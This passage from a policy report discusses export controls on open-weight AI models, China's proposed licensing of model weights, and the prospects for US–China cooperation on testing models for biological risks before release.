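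But GLM-5.2 was no substitute for Fable 5. Its hacking ability was close to that of a closed model about four months older, so whatever frightened officials about Fable did not become downloadable that week. The timing also does not show that the order drove customers to Z.ai. We would need to know how many moved and whether they stayed after 1 July. The extra safeguards added when Fable returned are a point in favour of closed models, since Anthropic could apply them to every user.

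*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), an analysis on the Lawfare website, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". Obvious candidates include chips and weights that are still private. American export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some very large closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. There is also a dispute about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

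### China's proposed licence for weights

China may be about to control the export of weights more directly. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. A large model's weights, source code and training methods would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

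- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, but that four had more than 2 trillion weights. The condition about rankings is the vaguest, since there are many rankings and they give different results.

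Two exceptions make China's draft AI export curbs much less drastic for open models. The curbs would not cover technology that is already public, and exports of open-source AI could get a licence automatically, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An automatic licence would let the government know about a release without stopping it, but officials could stop later releases by making approval less automatic. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can stop open releases without doing so now.

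The proposal was still pending on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it. One part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives the licensing of model weights to foreigners as an example. It is less clear whether a developer must register before putting weights on a public website. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls the range of activities requiring registration "unsettled".

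Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments. Its 2.8 trillion weights put it well over the proposed limit, so the draft has evidently not stopped large releases. It may even have encouraged some, since developers have a reason to publish big models before the rules become final, as ChinaTalk points out.

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent "misuse and abuse", and mentions attacks on infrastructure by non-state groups. The draft also protects Chinese technology from foreign competitors, and a licence would serve that purpose even for a harmless model. Its thresholds depend on a model's size and rank rather than how dangerous it is. But China's developers publish the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing has more power than any other government to decide which new abilities become downloadable.

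### Do national rules only move releases abroad?

In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

A national rule delays an ability only by as long as the country's developers are ahead of foreign ones. If an American company would have published a model in January and a Chinese company publishes an equal one in May, an American ban causes a four-month delay. In December 2026 a ban would not delay general ability at all, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of Ergo. Stoica's objection is therefore strong against an American ban on open weights. It is weaker against rules for closed models, which are still ahead, and it would be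 much weaker if the United States and China both had rules.

Like Amodei, supporters of common rules think the risk of biological weapons could lead the two governments to cooperate. To see why, suppose that publishing a powerful model benefits the developer's country by 5 but harms every country, including that one, by 8 because it makes an epidemic more likely. A second such model adds no further risk. If neither of two countries allows publication, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 5 − 8 = −3 and the other gets −8. If both do, each gets −3.

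A country that trusts the other to hold back does better by holding back too, since 0 is better than −3. If it expects the other to publish, it should publish as well, because −3 is better than −8. Each country needs evidence of what the other will do, but they don't need to like each other or share values. Hacking is harder to agree on, because the victims may mostly be in the other country. If publication does only 2 units of harm to the publishing country, that country gains 3 by publishing alone.

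China appears to take the biological danger seriously. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes how the October draft would ban the export of some technology for modifying pathogens. But that rule covers laboratory technology and would not require anyone to test whether an open-weight model can help with biology.

The US and China have made little progress on joint testing. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Early in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI,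 but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Public accounts of the meeting mention no joint test of any model and no common limit for releasing one.

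The United States had issued its new chip rule three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Exchanging biological tests would require much less of the two governments. Each could run the tests on its own developers' models without showing the other any weights, although the most useful tests may contain details that neither wants to share.
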